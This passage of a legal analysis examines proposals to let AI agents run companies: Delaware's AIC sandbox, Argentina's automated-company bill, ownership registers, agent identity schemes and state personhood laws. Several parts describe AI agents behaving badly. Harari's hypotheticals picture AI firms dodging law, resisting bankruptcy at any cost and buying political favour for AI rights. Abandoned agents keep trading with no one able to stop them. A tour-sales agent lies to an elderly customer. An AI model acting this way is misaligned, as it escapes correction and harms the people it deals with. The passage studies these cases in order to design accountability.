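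During the trial, an AIC's member could not be a person, although the plan's supporters say it can be a person or an entity. The chapter on AICs allows human members, but it is subject to the sandbox rules, which admit only Delaware entities and define an entity in a way that excludes individuals. The applicant must itself become the member. Someone who wanted an AIC would therefore have to form an ordinary company first, which is cheap but puts a second layer of limited liability between that person and the agent.

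The same definition limits an AIC's customers, because it may test its business only with counterparties, which are also entities. Under the current draft, an AIC could sell bookkeeping to a restaurant chain but not to one of its waiters. Before doing business, it must tell the customer who its member is, when the trial ends, where to complain, and that the state doesn't endorse it.

### The capital test

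The member must pay in enough cash, or safe short-term securities, to make the company "adequately capitalized", and must add more when necessary. The company passes the test if it

- can stay in business
- has enough capital for the kind of business it does
- can pay its debts as they fall due
- has assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum amount
- holds at least that minimum in cash or short-term securities.

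The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it is $100,000. An AIC with $150,000 in the bank and $40,000 of debts passes, because it needs more than $140,000 in cash. If a customer then brings a claim that adds $20,000 to its liabilities, it needs more than $160,000 and fails until the member adds cash. An agent whose wealth is all in crypto would probably fail however much it holds, because the draft defines cash as money, currency and bank balances.

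### What an agent knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or meant. A buyer who sues for fraud usually has to show that the seller knew a statement was false, which is difficult if the seller is a language model. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

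If an agent sold a used forklift as safe while its files contained a recall notice for that model, the buyer would not have to show that the agent had consulted the notice. This helps victims, although "can derive" may be too broad, since a capable model can derive many facts that it never has reason to think about. The word "presume" suggests that the company could offer evidence to the contrary, but the draft does not specify what evidence would be enough. The presumptions apply to the company but not to its member, so they make it easier to win against the AIC than against its owner.

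### Who can stop it

An applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent at the end of the trial, or sooner if officials end its participation. It must also describe its emergency measures. TEE_HEE's makers could have sworn the oath truthfully because they could shut the agent down, even though they could not edit it or spend its money. The oath therefore does not require the ability to correct an agent or recover what it holds. The committee that admits applicants must judge whether their plans are good enough, but the draft does not require anyone to test whether the agent can be shut down.

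The sandbox's administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone she designates, can suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve if the administrator has reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken the law or is about to. Harm to the state's interests is also a ground. The participant can appeal to the committee, whose ten voting members include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, but the Secretary of State chairs it. The draft allows no further appeal. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can also dissolve an AIC at the request of a creditor or the state.

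The sponsors' article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), mentions only a milder power, which lets officials ask the court to dissolve an AIC. John Nay, who co-wrote the *Science* article on putting AI into legal forms, runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so she would hold the stronger power that the article omits.

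The sandbox would last 30 months after it opens, and each participant would have 24 months to finish its test. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The draft is less clear about whether the companies would also end. A participant must stop offering its service when the trial ends, but the end of the trial is not listed as an event that dissolves an AIC, and the draft otherwise lets these companies exist indefinitely.

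### When the member has to pay

As with ordinary LLCs, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it owns the company. Courts sometimes hold an owner responsible because the company was really the owner's tool. Under the draft, that argument alone would fail for an AIC if the company had adequate capital when the harm occurred.

The member does become liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" to include violations that the member should have known about. The member is also liable if it lets the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. A vague purpose would weaken that exception, so the draft requires the purpose to be reasonably detailed.

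The duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalized could reach further than any of these exceptions, because creditors can enforce it themselves. If a court read the duty literally, an AIC that owed $5 million after an accident would fail the capital test, and its member would have to make up the difference. That would nearly abolish limited liability. But under another clause, a member does not owe the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" just for being a member. A court would have to reconcile the two, and the sponsors probably did not mean owners to cover every loss. Even a creditor who won the argument might collect little, because every member during the trial program is itself a company with limited liability. An applicant must prove that it has adequate capital of its own, but the draft sets no separate test for that capital after admission.

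### If the member dies, dissolves or leaves

A person stops being an AIC's member on death, bankruptcy or loss of legal capacity, and an entity stops on dissolution or bankruptcy. An AIC with no member dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot change this. Bayern's plan for ordinary LLCs depends on the company continuing without a member.

The draft has no provision for a member simply to withdraw. A member may transfer its whole interest to another eligible member, but the transfer is void unless the company amends its public certificate to name the new member. A member that dissolves still owes any capital it failed to contribute.

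The law is weakest after dissolution. The last member's legal representative "may" wind up the company, but nobody has to. The court can appoint a receiver, and the company may continue trading for a reasonable time to preserve the value of its assets. If the heirs knew nothing about the company, the agent could keep working after dissolution until a creditor complained or an official noticed that the reports had stopped.

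### Could the member be a company with no members?

The draft requires a human representative but not a human owner. An AIC's member must be a living person or one of the listed Delaware entities, and the only exclusion is that it cannot be another AIC. As worded, the draft could allow an LLC with no members of its own to qualify as the member.

That route works only if Delaware lets an LLC go without members for long, which is unsettled. If the memberless LLC dissolved, it would stop being the AIC's member, and the AIC would dissolve too.

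A version of Bayern's arrangement, in which two companies own each other, avoids this difficulty. A founder owns an LLC, which is the sole member of an AIC. Once the committee has admitted them, the founder gives the LLC to the AIC, so each company becomes the other's only member. The rule against AICs owning AICs does not forbid this, because the AIC owns only the LLC. However, a court might treat the circular ownership as an evasion, and the AIC's stated purpose would have to be broad enough to let it own the LLC.

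The committee could refuse an applicant with no human owner, but the founder could leave after admission. The draft requires the AIC to disclose a change of member but does not itself require notice when the member's owners change, so the public certificate would still name the same LLC. A human would still be listed as the representative, but that person need not own anything or have any power over the agent. The legislature could prevent this by requiring a human owner behind the member and a report whenever that owner changes.

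### The argument over the Delaware draft

Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, says Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with harm that AI-run companies might cause, and has said little about who would be admitted to the sandbox. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania said the idea "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourced liability. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’: Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative* reports both criticisms. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an overly generous and poorly justified liability shield, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

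Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying "to define where exactly liability lands" and not to shield anyone from it. The draft partly supports her, because its capital duty and broad definition of a willful violation are stricter than what owners of ordinary LLCs usually face. Baker's worry is strongest about the clause that stops victims from arguing that the company was its owner's tool. How generous that clause is depends on the minimum capital. If the Secretary of State set it at $10,000, the protection would be very cheap.

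Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply to Hoffman that AI agents will trade anyway. They argue that a ban would fail, and that without a lawful way to operate, the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. But a founder who wants anonymity is unlikely to apply for a trial with audits, a capital test and a committee. The sandbox would mostly attract businesses that courts can already reach, so it would probably produce useful evidence about AI management but have little effect on ownerless agents. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, makes a more modest case for the plan. He says that so many companies form in Delaware that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the question.

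In October 2026, Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. Comer's complaint about secrecy is hard to dismiss, even if the draft has merit, because Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership behind the plan and the state had declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying the company.

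Delaware's 2026 legislative session ended on 1 July, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026). Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026) reports that the proposal must wait until the legislature returns in January 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax.

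### What Milei announced and what the bill says

Argentina's proposal is a small part of a bill for a new general companies law, which would replace the one from 1972. The government sent the bill to the Senate on 29 May 2026, according to La Nación's *Ley de sociedades* (2026). President Javier Milei presented the proposal to foreign readers in the *Financial Times* in early June. Harari (2026), in *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, quotes him as writing that human shareholders would be possible but not necessary.

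According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, Milei wrote in his article that companies would still have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, the humans who own or control them. He also argued that existing law does not suit autonomous organisations, citing a 2023 ruling that the members of bZx DAO, later called Ooki DAO, could be partners without limited liability.

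The Argentine government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a common activity. Article 14 applies to any company that pursues its purpose through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. The company must declare in its statutes that it operates this way and put "Automatizada" in its name, and it is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same article from the bill that reached the Senate.

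A company that operates without employees still has owners, and its founding document must identify every member. A company can be a member of another company, so Milei was right in the narrow sense that the direct shareholder need not be human. But the draft forbids hidden members and people who lend their names, and makes both groups liable without limit if the company cannot pay. That rule could deter some of the arrangements Bayern proposed, such as the 1,000 paid strangers, if a court decided that the strangers were members only in appearance.

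The more important human is the administrator. An automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations, according to a Reuters analysis that CNA published in July 2026. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who co-wrote the bill, compared automated companies to supermarkets without cashiers. Cunningham said it would be "too wild a first step to dispense with human agency entirely".

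The bill also gives DAOs a legal form and requires them to identify their token holders. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, expects this to put off an industry that values anonymity. The president's office replied that anonymous DAOs could carry on outside the new regime but would not get its legal benefits. Fossaceca explains in *Algocracia y DAO* that, under the bill, a DAO's administrator is liable for harm resulting from his own intentional wrongdoing, abuse of his powers or breach of the law.

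### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that these corporations could own assets, hire people, sue and donate to political campaigns with no human involved or responsible. He argued that AI companies would become experts in legal loopholes and that the threat of prison means nothing to an AI (La Nación, *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa*). He compared bankruptcy to death for an AI executive, which would presumably do anything to avoid it (MDZ, *Un filósofo israelí cuestionó que Javier Milei le dé personalidad jurídica*). He later imagined a country's richest company, run by AI, giving money to politicians in return for more rights for AIs (Ámbito, *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei*).

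Milei replied on 18 June in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI companies are riskier, people have more need of a legal person whose assets they can claim. He added that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron scandal. He also saw a contradiction in Harari's account of punishment, because if bankruptcy is death to an AI, it has more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful.

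The contradiction is weaker than Milei thinks. Fear of bankruptcy makes a healthy company cautious, but a failing company has little left to lose. If it has $10,000 and owes $100,000 tomorrow, an illegal gamble might save it, and the creditors bear most of the loss if the gamble fails. A human executive who took that gamble could still go to prison. The comparison with death is also doubtful, because a company's bankruptcy does not delete the program that ran it.

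Milei's argument about assets is stronger, but it holds only if the company has assets. Article 14 sets no special capital requirement and does not mention insurance, so in this respect Delaware's draft protects victims better. Harari's objection applies more to Milei's article than to the bill. If each company has a human administrator with a duty to supervise, prosecutors have someone to threaten with prison. It is unclear how closely one person could supervise an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, or a hundred companies that each run such an agent.

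### Progress in Argentina's Congress

Other disputes had nearly paralysed the Senate when the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, went to defend the bill in June. El Cronista's *Con un Senado paralizado Sturzenegger presenta la nueva Ley de Sociedades* reported that the bill had no chance of reaching the floor until normal business resumed. On 24 June, Sturzenegger told the committees there was no reason to think companies run by AI would be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*).

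A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, also covers automated companies. The title of the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* includes human responsibility, and the bill provides for identifying the real owners, so the idea of a human behind each company has support outside the government's bill. If the government's bill passes, it will take effect 180 days after publication.

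### How much of a human each bill keeps

| Role | Delaware draft | Argentine bill |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One member, which must be a Delaware entity during the trial; no rule that a human own that entity | One or more identified members, who may be companies; hidden members and nominees forbidden |
| Controller | A member that swears it can terminate the agent; officials who can order dissolution | A human administrator who must supervise the AI's decisions |
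| Beneficiary | The member, whose own owners need not be human | The members, but the statutes may send profits elsewhere |

Argentina's bill keeps a human as controller more clearly than Delaware's does. Under Delaware's bill, the controller is the member, which could be a company with nobody behind it. The only living person who must be named is a contact, who need not be able to stop the agent. Delaware's bill does more to ensure that there is money for victims and that someone has sworn the agent has an off switch.

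Neither bill guarantees a human beneficiary. Under Delaware's, either the agent or the member can choose to pay out profits, but neither has to, and if companies own each other in a circle, the profits would only pass from one company to another. Argentina's draft lets a company's statutes provide for any use of the profits, so a company could lawfully reinvest everything. An agent in such a company could pay out nothing, the condition under which ownerless agents grow fastest, and also have the access to credit and courts that ownerless agents lack.

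## Registers of beneficial owners as a model for AI agents

Delaware's draft requires an AI company to name its member, but not the human who owns that member. Governments have tried for more than twenty years to identify the human owners of ordinary companies. A register of beneficial owners is an official list that matches companies to the humans who ultimately own or control them, and a government could keep a similar list for AI agents.

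### What the American register asked

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 to help investigators find the people behind shell companies, which exist in law but do little or no business. From 1 January 2024, corporations, LLCs and similar companies had to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights financial crime. The 23 exempt kinds of company included banks, which other regulators already supervise, and firms with an American office, more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million a year in US sales. The reporting requirement therefore applied mostly to small companies with few staff, and a company run by a program would usually look like one of them.

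Each company had to report every human being who passed either of these tests:

- owning or controlling at least 25% of the company
- having substantial control over it, for example as a senior officer or through the power to appoint one

Suppose Ana owned 60% of a laundry company, her brother owned 30%, their cousin owned 10%, and a hired manager ran it. The company had to report Ana, her brother and the manager to FinCEN, giving each person's name, date of birth, address and identity document. If the brother held his share on behalf of a friend, the company had to report the friend instead. It had 30 days to report any change. Anyone who wilfully lied or failed to report risked a civil penalty of about $500 a day, a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

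A zero-member LLC could not have truthfully named a beneficial owner, because no human would have met either the ownership test or the substantial control test. FinCEN expected every company to have at least one person with substantial control, so it provided no answer for a company with none. The penalties would not have helped much either, because once the founder had left, nobody inside the company could have been sent to prison.

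### How American companies left the register

In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their foreign owners. FinCEN also plans to delete the records it believes Americans supplied. An Ohio LLC such as Manfred's therefore doesn't have to tell FinCEN who owns or controls it.

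The Act itself remains in force. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, as National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* explains, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in October 2026. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the final rule, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). They argue that the Treasury has nullified the Act by exempting 99.9% of the companies that should report. That is a strong argument, because a power to make exceptions is normally meant to leave most of the rule in place. The states also say that deleting the records would break federal record-keeping rules, as Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports. Even if they lose, a later administration could restore reporting, but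 it might have to collect the information again.

American banks must still ask company customers who their owners are, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons*. A company that keeps all its money in a crypto wallet can avoid the question by never opening a bank account.

### International, European and British rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, covers company ownership in its Recommendation 24. It asks each country to make sure that officials can quickly get accurate and current information about who owns a company. Since 2022, it has expected countries to keep a register or have something equally efficient. The FATF's method for finding the owner has three steps:

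1. Look for the humans who have a controlling share. The FATF offers 25% as an example of a threshold.
2. If that finds nobody, or leaves doubt, look for humans who control the company in some other way.
3. If that also finds nobody, name the human who is the company's senior manager.

The main systems differ in where they draw the line and in what they do when nobody crosses it:

| System | Ownership test | If the tests find nobody | Who can look |
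|---|---|---|---|
| United States, before the exemption | At least 25% | The rules assume that somebody has substantial control | Officials, and banks with the customer's consent |
| European Union | More than 25%; at least 25% from July 2027 | The company gives its senior managers' details | Officials, banks and people with a legitimate interest |
| United Kingdom | More than 25% | The company states that it has no such person | Anyone, online |

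Small differences in wording can change who counts as an owner. If four friends each own a quarter of a company, the American test counts all four and the British share test counts none. The EU once required its registers to be open to everyone, but its Court of Justice struck that rule down in 2022 because it intruded too far on owners' privacy. A public register of agents in Europe could face the same objection, since it would show which software a person uses and perhaps what for.

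### When the senior manager is software

The FATF's third step, identifying a human manager, works well for a company with thousands of small shareholders. The manager may not own the company, but she knows the business and the police can question her. Bayern's company with 1,000 paid strangers would also reach the third step, because each stranger owns 0.1% and a program makes the decisions, but it has no human manager to identify.

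In practice, somebody would probably enter a person's name on the register. It might be the lawyer whom Bayern suggests hiring to defend the company, or a director who signs whatever documents arrive. That person's entry would look the same as a real manager's. The British rule is better in one respect, because a company can truthfully state that it has nobody to register, and officials can search for such statements.

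To keep a human behind every agent, a register would have to reject that answer and refuse registration until a human with the power to stop the agent took on the role. The human administrator in Argentina's bill would qualify, but the representative in Delaware's draft would not, because that person need only receive legal papers.

### False names and paid ones

Registers of beneficial owners have had trouble getting companies to file. FinCEN expected reports from about 32 million companies in the first year but had received roughly 10 million by early December 2024, less than a month before the main deadline. Some owners were hiding, but many had probably never heard of the rule or were waiting for the courts to decide whether it was lawful. FinCEN could not easily tell these groups apart, which is a serious weakness in a register meant to identify hidden owners.

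Other companies file implausible information. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that the British register listed about 4,000 owners under the age of two, and five people who together controlled more than 6,000 companies. Kevin Brewer, a businessman, had earlier registered a company with the government minister Vince Cable as a director, without Cable's knowledge, to show that nobody checked the filings. The authorities prosecuted him after he told them what he had done.

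Britain began requiring new directors and owners to prove their identity in November 2025, and gave existing ones a year to comply. The checks should remove entries for toddlers and for ministers who did not know they were listed, but it is too early to measure their effect on people who lend their names for money. Some of LoPucki's examples of hidden controllers involved paid stand-in directors, who would have passed the checks with their own passports and faces.

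Control of an agent is easier to test than control of a company. A registrar could ask the registered person to pause the agent for one minute and check whether it stopped. A stand-in with no access would fail. A stand-in given a working off switch by the real owner would pass, but then a human could stop the agent. The registrar would need to repeat the test, perhaps every year, because a person who passes can later lose access.

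### What an agent register would have to change

A register of agents would need the same parts as a register of companies, but each part would work differently:

| Part | Companies | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers registration | Forming the company | Renting a server, opening an account or spending above a limit |
| Who files | The company's officers | The launcher |
| Who verifies | The registrar, a bank or an approved firm | A hosting firm, a payment firm or an approved checker |
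| What happens without registration | Fines or prison for people; no bank account | No server, account or payments from firms that check |

The hardest part to copy is the event that triggers registration. A company does not exist until the state registers it, so every founder has to go through the state, whereas an agent exists as soon as somebody runs the program. The existing blockchain register of agents, ERC-8004, is voluntary and accepts a wallet address as the owner. A mandatory register would have to work through what agents buy and the firms that sell it to them.

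Filing details for an agent is difficult because the person who launched it may be anonymous, or may have died by the time the details change. Hosting firms would also have a conflict of interest in verifying those details, since they lose a customer whenever they refuse an agent. In Sharman's experiment with firms that form companies, almost half did not ask for proper identification, which suggests that hosting firms would often skip checks if nobody supervised them.

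### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a register built around a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. The proposal is meant to provide two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an AI's actions to a human who can answer for them. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself, as an entity that has stable goals and that a court can usefully punish.

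They think the law needs thick identity because punishing owners is not enough. If a Walmart employee started killing people, a legal system that could punish only Walmart would do little to deter the employee. An agent's owner may also be dead, abroad or unable to pay. An A-corp would have its own property, which a court could take even if it could not find the owner.

The system would work through cryptographic keys:

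1. The human owner forms the A-corp, discloses the ownership, and gives an AI manager a private key.
2. The manager issues tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. One of its copies might be able to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
3. A national register stores the matching public keys and the limits on each agent's authority.
4. When an agent tries to buy something, the seller checks its credential against the register, which takes a fraction of a second.

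The register would not need to record how many AIs the company used or whether two copies counted as the same agent. Any act that carried the company's credential would be the company's act, even if a careless manager had given the credential to the wrong AI. That rule should help victims, who would not have to work out which copy had cheated them, but the company's owner would still have limited liability.

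Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's need for money. A manager that gave full powers to an AI with different goals would soon lose the A-corp's assets, so it has a reason to share control only with AIs that want the same things. A-corps that got this wrong would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single agents that avoid lawsuits. This may be true of capable agents that plan ahead. The threat of a court seizing its wallet would not change the behaviour of an abandoned translation program with fixed software, although the seizure could still compensate the program's victims.

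The ownership rule would block several of Bayern's arrangements if the law applied it strictly. A-corps must have identifiable human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was recorded publicly, as with land. A founder could not quietly transfer his company to another company and disappear. The proposal needs a register of owners, but Arbel and colleagues' example of a law that identifies owners is the Corporate Transparency Act, which FinCEN no longer applies to American companies.

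They do not expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check its credentials beforehand, some agents will present false ones, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know. They would therefore require agents to register and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to legitimate finance. They answer LoPucki's fear that such companies would move to the most permissive country by arguing that a government can set conditions on access to American markets and computing, wherever the company was formed.

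### Tying an agent to a face

An A-corp's key shows that an agent has authority, but a thief can copy a key and use it with different software. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to prove who is operating an agent and which program is running. The owner passes an identity check, registers on a blockchain without publishing their name, and then registers the agent under an identifier that includes a hash of its code. When another party asks, the agent produces a zero-knowledge proof that the registered program ran and that its operator's face matched the owner's.

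The face check turns each image into a list of 128 numbers. If u is the list from the camera and v is the stored list, the person passes when

(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ≥ τ

The left side measures how closely the two lists, u and v, point in the same direction, and τ is the pass mark. Identical lists score 1, the highest possible result. A pass therefore shows that the lists match, but not that one of them came from a live camera. The agent's own settings file contains the stored list, so software that could read the file might submit that list twice and pass the check long after the agent's owner had died, unless a trusted camera signed each new image.

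The prototype is also slow. Lin and colleagues report that making each proof took 15 to 40 seconds, while checking one took less than a tenth of a second. Each proof also contains the history of those before it, so proofs grow by about 250 kilobytes with every exchange. At 40 seconds per proof, an agent would spend more than ten hours making proofs for 1,000 exchanges, and the last one would be about 250 megabytes. The system might suit large purchases, but not an agent that makes thousands of five-cent payments.

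Its most useful feature for preventing ownerless agents is a signed permission from the owner that names a task and expires on a set date. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) also uses permissions with a time limit, partly to stop owners from denying that an agent was theirs. If an agent's owner dies, nobody renews the permission, and anyone who checks will refuse to deal with the agent once the permission expires. The agent therefore loses its standing when its owner does nothing, which reverses the usual problem with abandonment. This would work even on an agent whose launcher had locked himself out, as long as other people checked the permission.

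### Agents that never ask, and owners in name only

A register has no effect on an agent that never needs a service requiring registration. An abandoned agent could already have a prepaid server, run a free model and trade through contracts on a blockchain. Those contracts could not block it, just as Tornado Cash's pools could not block North Korean hackers. Arbel and colleagues compare an unregistered agent to a person without a bank account, and expect firms that sell computing to prefer A-corps because the law would protect them if the buyer didn't pay. But a firm that takes payment in advance hardly needs that protection. Penalties for selling to unregistered agents would give it a stronger reason to turn them away, provided it operated somewhere that could enforce them.

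The register could still help by raising costs for agents outside it. If firms willing to serve unregistered agents charged twice as much for computing, the most profitable agent in the earlier budget would go from gaining $137 a month to losing $583, and its $5,000 would run out in less than nine months. An agent with a large fortune could afford the higher price for years.

Even a registered agent could name a stand-in as its owner. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that invents its own human owner, but paying a real person to pose as one would be easier. Someone listed as the owner of 4,000 agents would look less suspicious than the owner of 4,000 companies, because they may simply run a busy warehouse. Limited liability also makes the job fairly safe, since a stand-in who has put no money into an A-corp has little to lose if it fails. Governments could make the job less attractive by requiring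 the company to hold real capital and by prosecuting people who falsely claim to control an agent.

Honest registrations can also go out of date. When a registered owner dies, the entry still shows a verified human until somebody reports the death or a renewal date passes. Officials could then find the names of the agent and its last owner in the expired entry, but the expiry would not give the agent a new owner.

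## Rules that assign an unowned agent to a human, and suits against the agent itself

A register can at best supply the name of an agent's last owner. A legislature could make that person answer for the agent as its deemed owner, someone the law treats as the owner even though they no longer have title or control. England has had such a rule for animals since 1971. Under the Animals Act, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does, and someone who loses or abandons the animal remains its keeper until another person takes it on. If a man turns a lynx loose and it kills a farmer's sheep a month later, he owes the farmer for the sheep.

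No government seems to have passed an equivalent for AI agents. American states have legislated instead on whether a defendant can blame the AI and whether an AI can be a legal person.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. If a removal company's AI booking agent sends a family's furniture to the wrong city, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the agent chose the address on its own.

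The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the mistake, that something else caused the loss, or that another firm shares the blame. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in an article on Mondaq that the law does not make anyone strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. The law removes one of the defendant's excuses. That would help a victim suing a launcher who had deliberately locked himself out of an agent and then pointed to its independence, but not a victim who can't find the launcher.

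### States that deny AI personhood

No AI system has legal personhood anywhere yet, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and lawmakers in several American states want to keep it that way. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) studied the first two statutes denying it, from Idaho and Utah. The sponsors of both were mainly reacting to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and AI was a side issue. Idaho's sponsor warned her colleagues about a tree that owned itself and about brothels staffed by robots.

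Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) bars personhood for AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, points out in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that courts count as governmental entities. It argues that the Utah law is vague and unconstitutional, and its case was still pending in June 2026.

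Other states have followed, though fewer than is usually reported. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that at least nine states had introduced or enacted such laws, and listed North Dakota's 2023 law among those enacted. But Liebman shows that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban before passing the bill, which now only defines the word "person". Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 under which "person" does not include AI, software or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved it. The bill apparently went no further, since in June High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that its sponsor hoped to bring his ideas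 back in future sessions. Bills were pending that month in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

In his Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost objects that none of these laws expires or provides for a scientific review. He suggests requiring legislators to vote on them again after ten years.

The more immediate problem for someone harmed by an ownerless agent is that these laws rule out the agent as a defendant without naming another. Utah defines personhood as legal rights and obligations, so its courts may not treat an agent as owing anybody compensation. The laws also don't clearly stop Bayern's zero-member LLC, because there the company is the legal person and the program only makes its decisions. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who thinks Idaho should drop its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI.

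### Ohio's HB 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes closer to a deemed-owner rule. Representative Claggett introduced it in September 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page still showed it in committee in April 2026, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year. Besides denying AI personhood, it would do the following:

- **Office.** An AI could not serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in a similar role, and any appointment would be void.
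- **Property.** An AI could not own anything. Assets associated with it would belong to whoever is responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation".
- **Harm.** The owner or user who directed the AI would be responsible for the harm it caused, and its developer would be liable only for a defect.
- **Lawsuits.** Any attempt to hold the AI itself liable would be void.

The bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, or otherwise exercises authority over it, so a person who launches an agent could be its owner without holding legal title to it. But those verbs are in the present tense, and the bill has no clause like the one in the Animals Act that keeps responsibility with the last keeper. A launcher who had given up all control could argue that he was no longer the owner, and a deemed-owner rule is most needed in that situation.

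The property clause has a similar gap. Suppose an abandoned agent has $50,000 in its wallet. The model's developer, the heirs of the person who launched it and the firm that operates the server could each claim to be the person responsible. The bill does not rank their claims, and the winner would still need the private key to move the money.

The Ohio bill's ban on AI managers conflicts with Delaware's draft, which requires the agent to be the manager. Ohio would normally let another state's rules govern how that state's companies are managed, but the bill covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" and makes no exception for companies formed elsewhere.

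Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), written for Ohio's legislators, notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" (behaviour that an AI's makers did not program) but does not use the term elsewhere. The bill's rule on harm therefore makes no allowance for owners who did not foresee what their AI did.

### The phantom agent

Gervais and Nay, who in 2023 wanted to put AI systems into legal forms such as companies, have since worked out how courts could deal with an agent that has no legal form. They argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that the law has never needed to look inside a mind to find intent. A company has no mind, yet courts treat what its managers know and intend as the company's own knowledge and intent. Courts could do the same with an agent's conduct, with the AI serving as "the means of attribution, not its target," as quoted in the Jones Walker article.

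They separate three matters that arguments about AI personhood often confuse. Status concerns whether something is a legal person, and they are content to leave AI without it. Attribution concerns whose intent and whose responsibility an act represents. Governance covers the practical arrangements, such as regulation and insurance. An agent's act can then have legal consequences for people even though the agent has no status. They propose that a court deciding whether to treat the act as intentional should weigh five factors:

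- how far the agent went beyond what a human told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to trust it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain afterwards
- where it was working, and whether the people it dealt with were vulnerable

Suppose a travel company tells an AI agent to fill a coach tour. The agent falsely tells an 80-year-old widower that only one seat is left, and repeats this after he declines twice. Nobody told the agent to lie, but its warm manner was a design choice and its customers are old. A court could treat the lie as intentional for a fraud claim and attribute it to the company.

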